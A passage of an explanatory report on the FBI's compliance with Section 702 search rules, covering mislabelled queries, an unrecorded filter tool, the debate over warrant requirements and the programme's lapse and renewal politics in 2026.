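A wrong label also greatly reduces the chance that anyone reads the search. A reviewer would certainly have read it if it had the right label. The division told the Inspector General that it planned to review four large field offices every other year and the rest every three or four years, and the recent reviews each covered 60 to 90 days. A single mislabeled search would therefore have about a 4 to 12 percent chance of falling within a reviewed period, plus a small chance of being selected for an FBI-wide sample.

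Most wrong labels seem to be mistakes, but not all. One employee labelled a US-person search as a non-US one to see the results without writing a justification. The search met the standard, and the FBI treated the case as negligence. The FBI has since closed this loophole by requiring the justification before the search runs. Another employee marked searches about members of media organisations as not sensitive. The FBI referred that employee for investigation into whether they had deliberately avoided seeking approval for the searches.

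Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in six. The media case was the only referral for suspected intentional or reckless conduct. That low number is reassuring about known violations but provides little evidence about searches that nobody reviewed.

### The filter tool

Some searches had no label because the FBI's main system did not record them as searches. When users looked at a foreign target's communications, an "advanced filter" listed the people in contact with that target. Users could pick a name, possibly an American's, and read that person's communications with the target.

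The National Security Division learned of the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers sometimes watch FBI staff at work during reviews and training, and have found other faulty functions in the system over the years. The log did not include these searches, so the lawyers could not have found them by reading it.

The division concluded that each use of the filter was a search under the law. Any searches for US persons among them probably lacked the required approval, justification and record, and no one could determine how many there were. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and later restored a version that records each search. The faulty version was therefore available for most of the year in which the division measured 98.6 percent compliance.

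The effect on that figure depends on an unknown number. The next table assumes that none of the unrecorded US-person searches followed the approval rules, but 95 percent of them met the search standard.

| Unrecorded US-person searches | Followed all the rules | Met the search standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 46.9% | 97.0% |

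The first measure could be badly wrong, while the second might hardly change. The 95 percent is only an illustration, but the division did expect that most filter searches met the standard if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed the results. That argument is weaker when the original search was about a foreigner, because the facts that justified reading a foreign official's email may give no reason to single out one American the official corresponded with.

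The division found no sign that anyone had used the filter for sensitive searches, but it acknowledged that someone might have. This is weak evidence that no one did, because there were no records.

### Did the reforms work?

There is a strong case that the audits worked against ordinary errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be conducting widespread improper searches for Americans, but cautioned that one year was too short to say the problems were over.

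The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The board, an independent federal agency, has not voted on the report, which its staff wrote. The staff reported 98.5 percent compliance for US-person searches from April to November 2024, and noted that each one now gets one review beforehand and two afterwards. They also repeated the board's earlier, unanimous finding that the programme would be a relatively poor tool for repressing dissent, because it prohibits comprehensive monitoring of any American. This is a good reason to doubt that Section 702 would be used for mass political surveillance, but a single search for a reporter's source could still do serious harm.

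Officials also point to the fall in searches, which means fewer intrusions whatever the error rate. The government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports that US-person searches fell 94 percent between 2022 and 2025, from 119,383 to 7,413.

Sensitive searches, by contrast, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, equivalent to about 4 and 11 percent of the reported US-person searches. These counts are not directly comparable with the Inspector General's 1,075, which covers a different twelve months and includes repeated searches. The searches most open to political abuse became more common while the overall total stayed low, a change that the compliance rate would not reveal. The increase could have an innocent explanation, such as more foreign plots against politicians or more careful labelling.

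The checks may also have discouraged legitimate searches. FBI employees told the Inspector General about colleagues who avoided searches because of paperwork, "audit fatigue" or fear of "FISA jail", their term for the penalties. None of those interviewed admitted to being reluctant themselves. Some officials worried that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. If the checks did discourage legitimate searches, the fall in searches is partly a drawback of the audits.

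Critics want a judge to approve the FBI's searches for Americans' information in advance. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that, because of the filter tool, the number of searches and the compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, and that other unrecorded search tools may exist. The critics' main objection would remain even with perfect records, because they believe that the Fourth Amendment requires approval from a neutral judge and that reviews inside the department cannot replace it.

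Critics also use the fall in searches to argue for warrants. The government used to say that warrants would overwhelm the courts, but it was then running more than 200,000 searches, and 7,413 would be far easier to handle. Most proposals would let the FBI check first whether the American had been in contact with a target. By the government's statistics, that would remove 62 to 98 percent of the applications, leaving between about 150 and 2,800 a year. Critics add that warrants would relieve "audit fatigue", because the court would refuse an agent with a weak case, who would otherwise be disciplined after the search.

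In February 2025, a federal district court became the first to rule that such searches require a warrant unless an exception applies. The case is on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The board's staff stress that US-person searches have helped avert threats to life and infrastructure.

A warrant requirement would work as a full audit carried out before the harm. The judge is outside the Justice Department, which matters most if officials there want the search. But the judge would still depend on the facts the agent supplied, and an agent who used a filter that nobody regarded as a search would not have applied for a warrant. A warrant requirement would therefore need a complete record of searches as much as the present audits do.

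### The position in December 2026

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The House of Representatives had voted against extending it the day before, according to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC. The court had approved another year of surveillance on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, which favours warrants, notes that this approval remains valid until March 2027.

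The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the old rules still apply to orders in force and that the court keeps its oversight powers. After those orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target unless Congress restores the law.

The 2024 act required review of every US-person search only until 20 April 2026, or earlier if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. Unless Congress moved that date when it extended the programme to June, the review now continues only if the Justice Department chooses to continue it. The Inspector General had recommended that the National Security Division keep reviewing every such search even after the requirement ended, and the FBI said it would continue to work with the division on this. The FBI's internal auditors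 would struggle to take over. During the Inspector General's review, their national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies.

The public also cannot read the court's latest assessment, an order from March 2026. In a letter read into the Congressional Record on 30 April, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate intelligence committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, but it was still unpublished in early December. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and of breaking the law to conceal the misuse. Until the government releases the order, outsiders cannot check that accusation against the court's findings or learn whether the high compliance rates of 2024 have lasted.

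Congress may act before the order comes out. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to renew the programme through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose doing so without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the programme.
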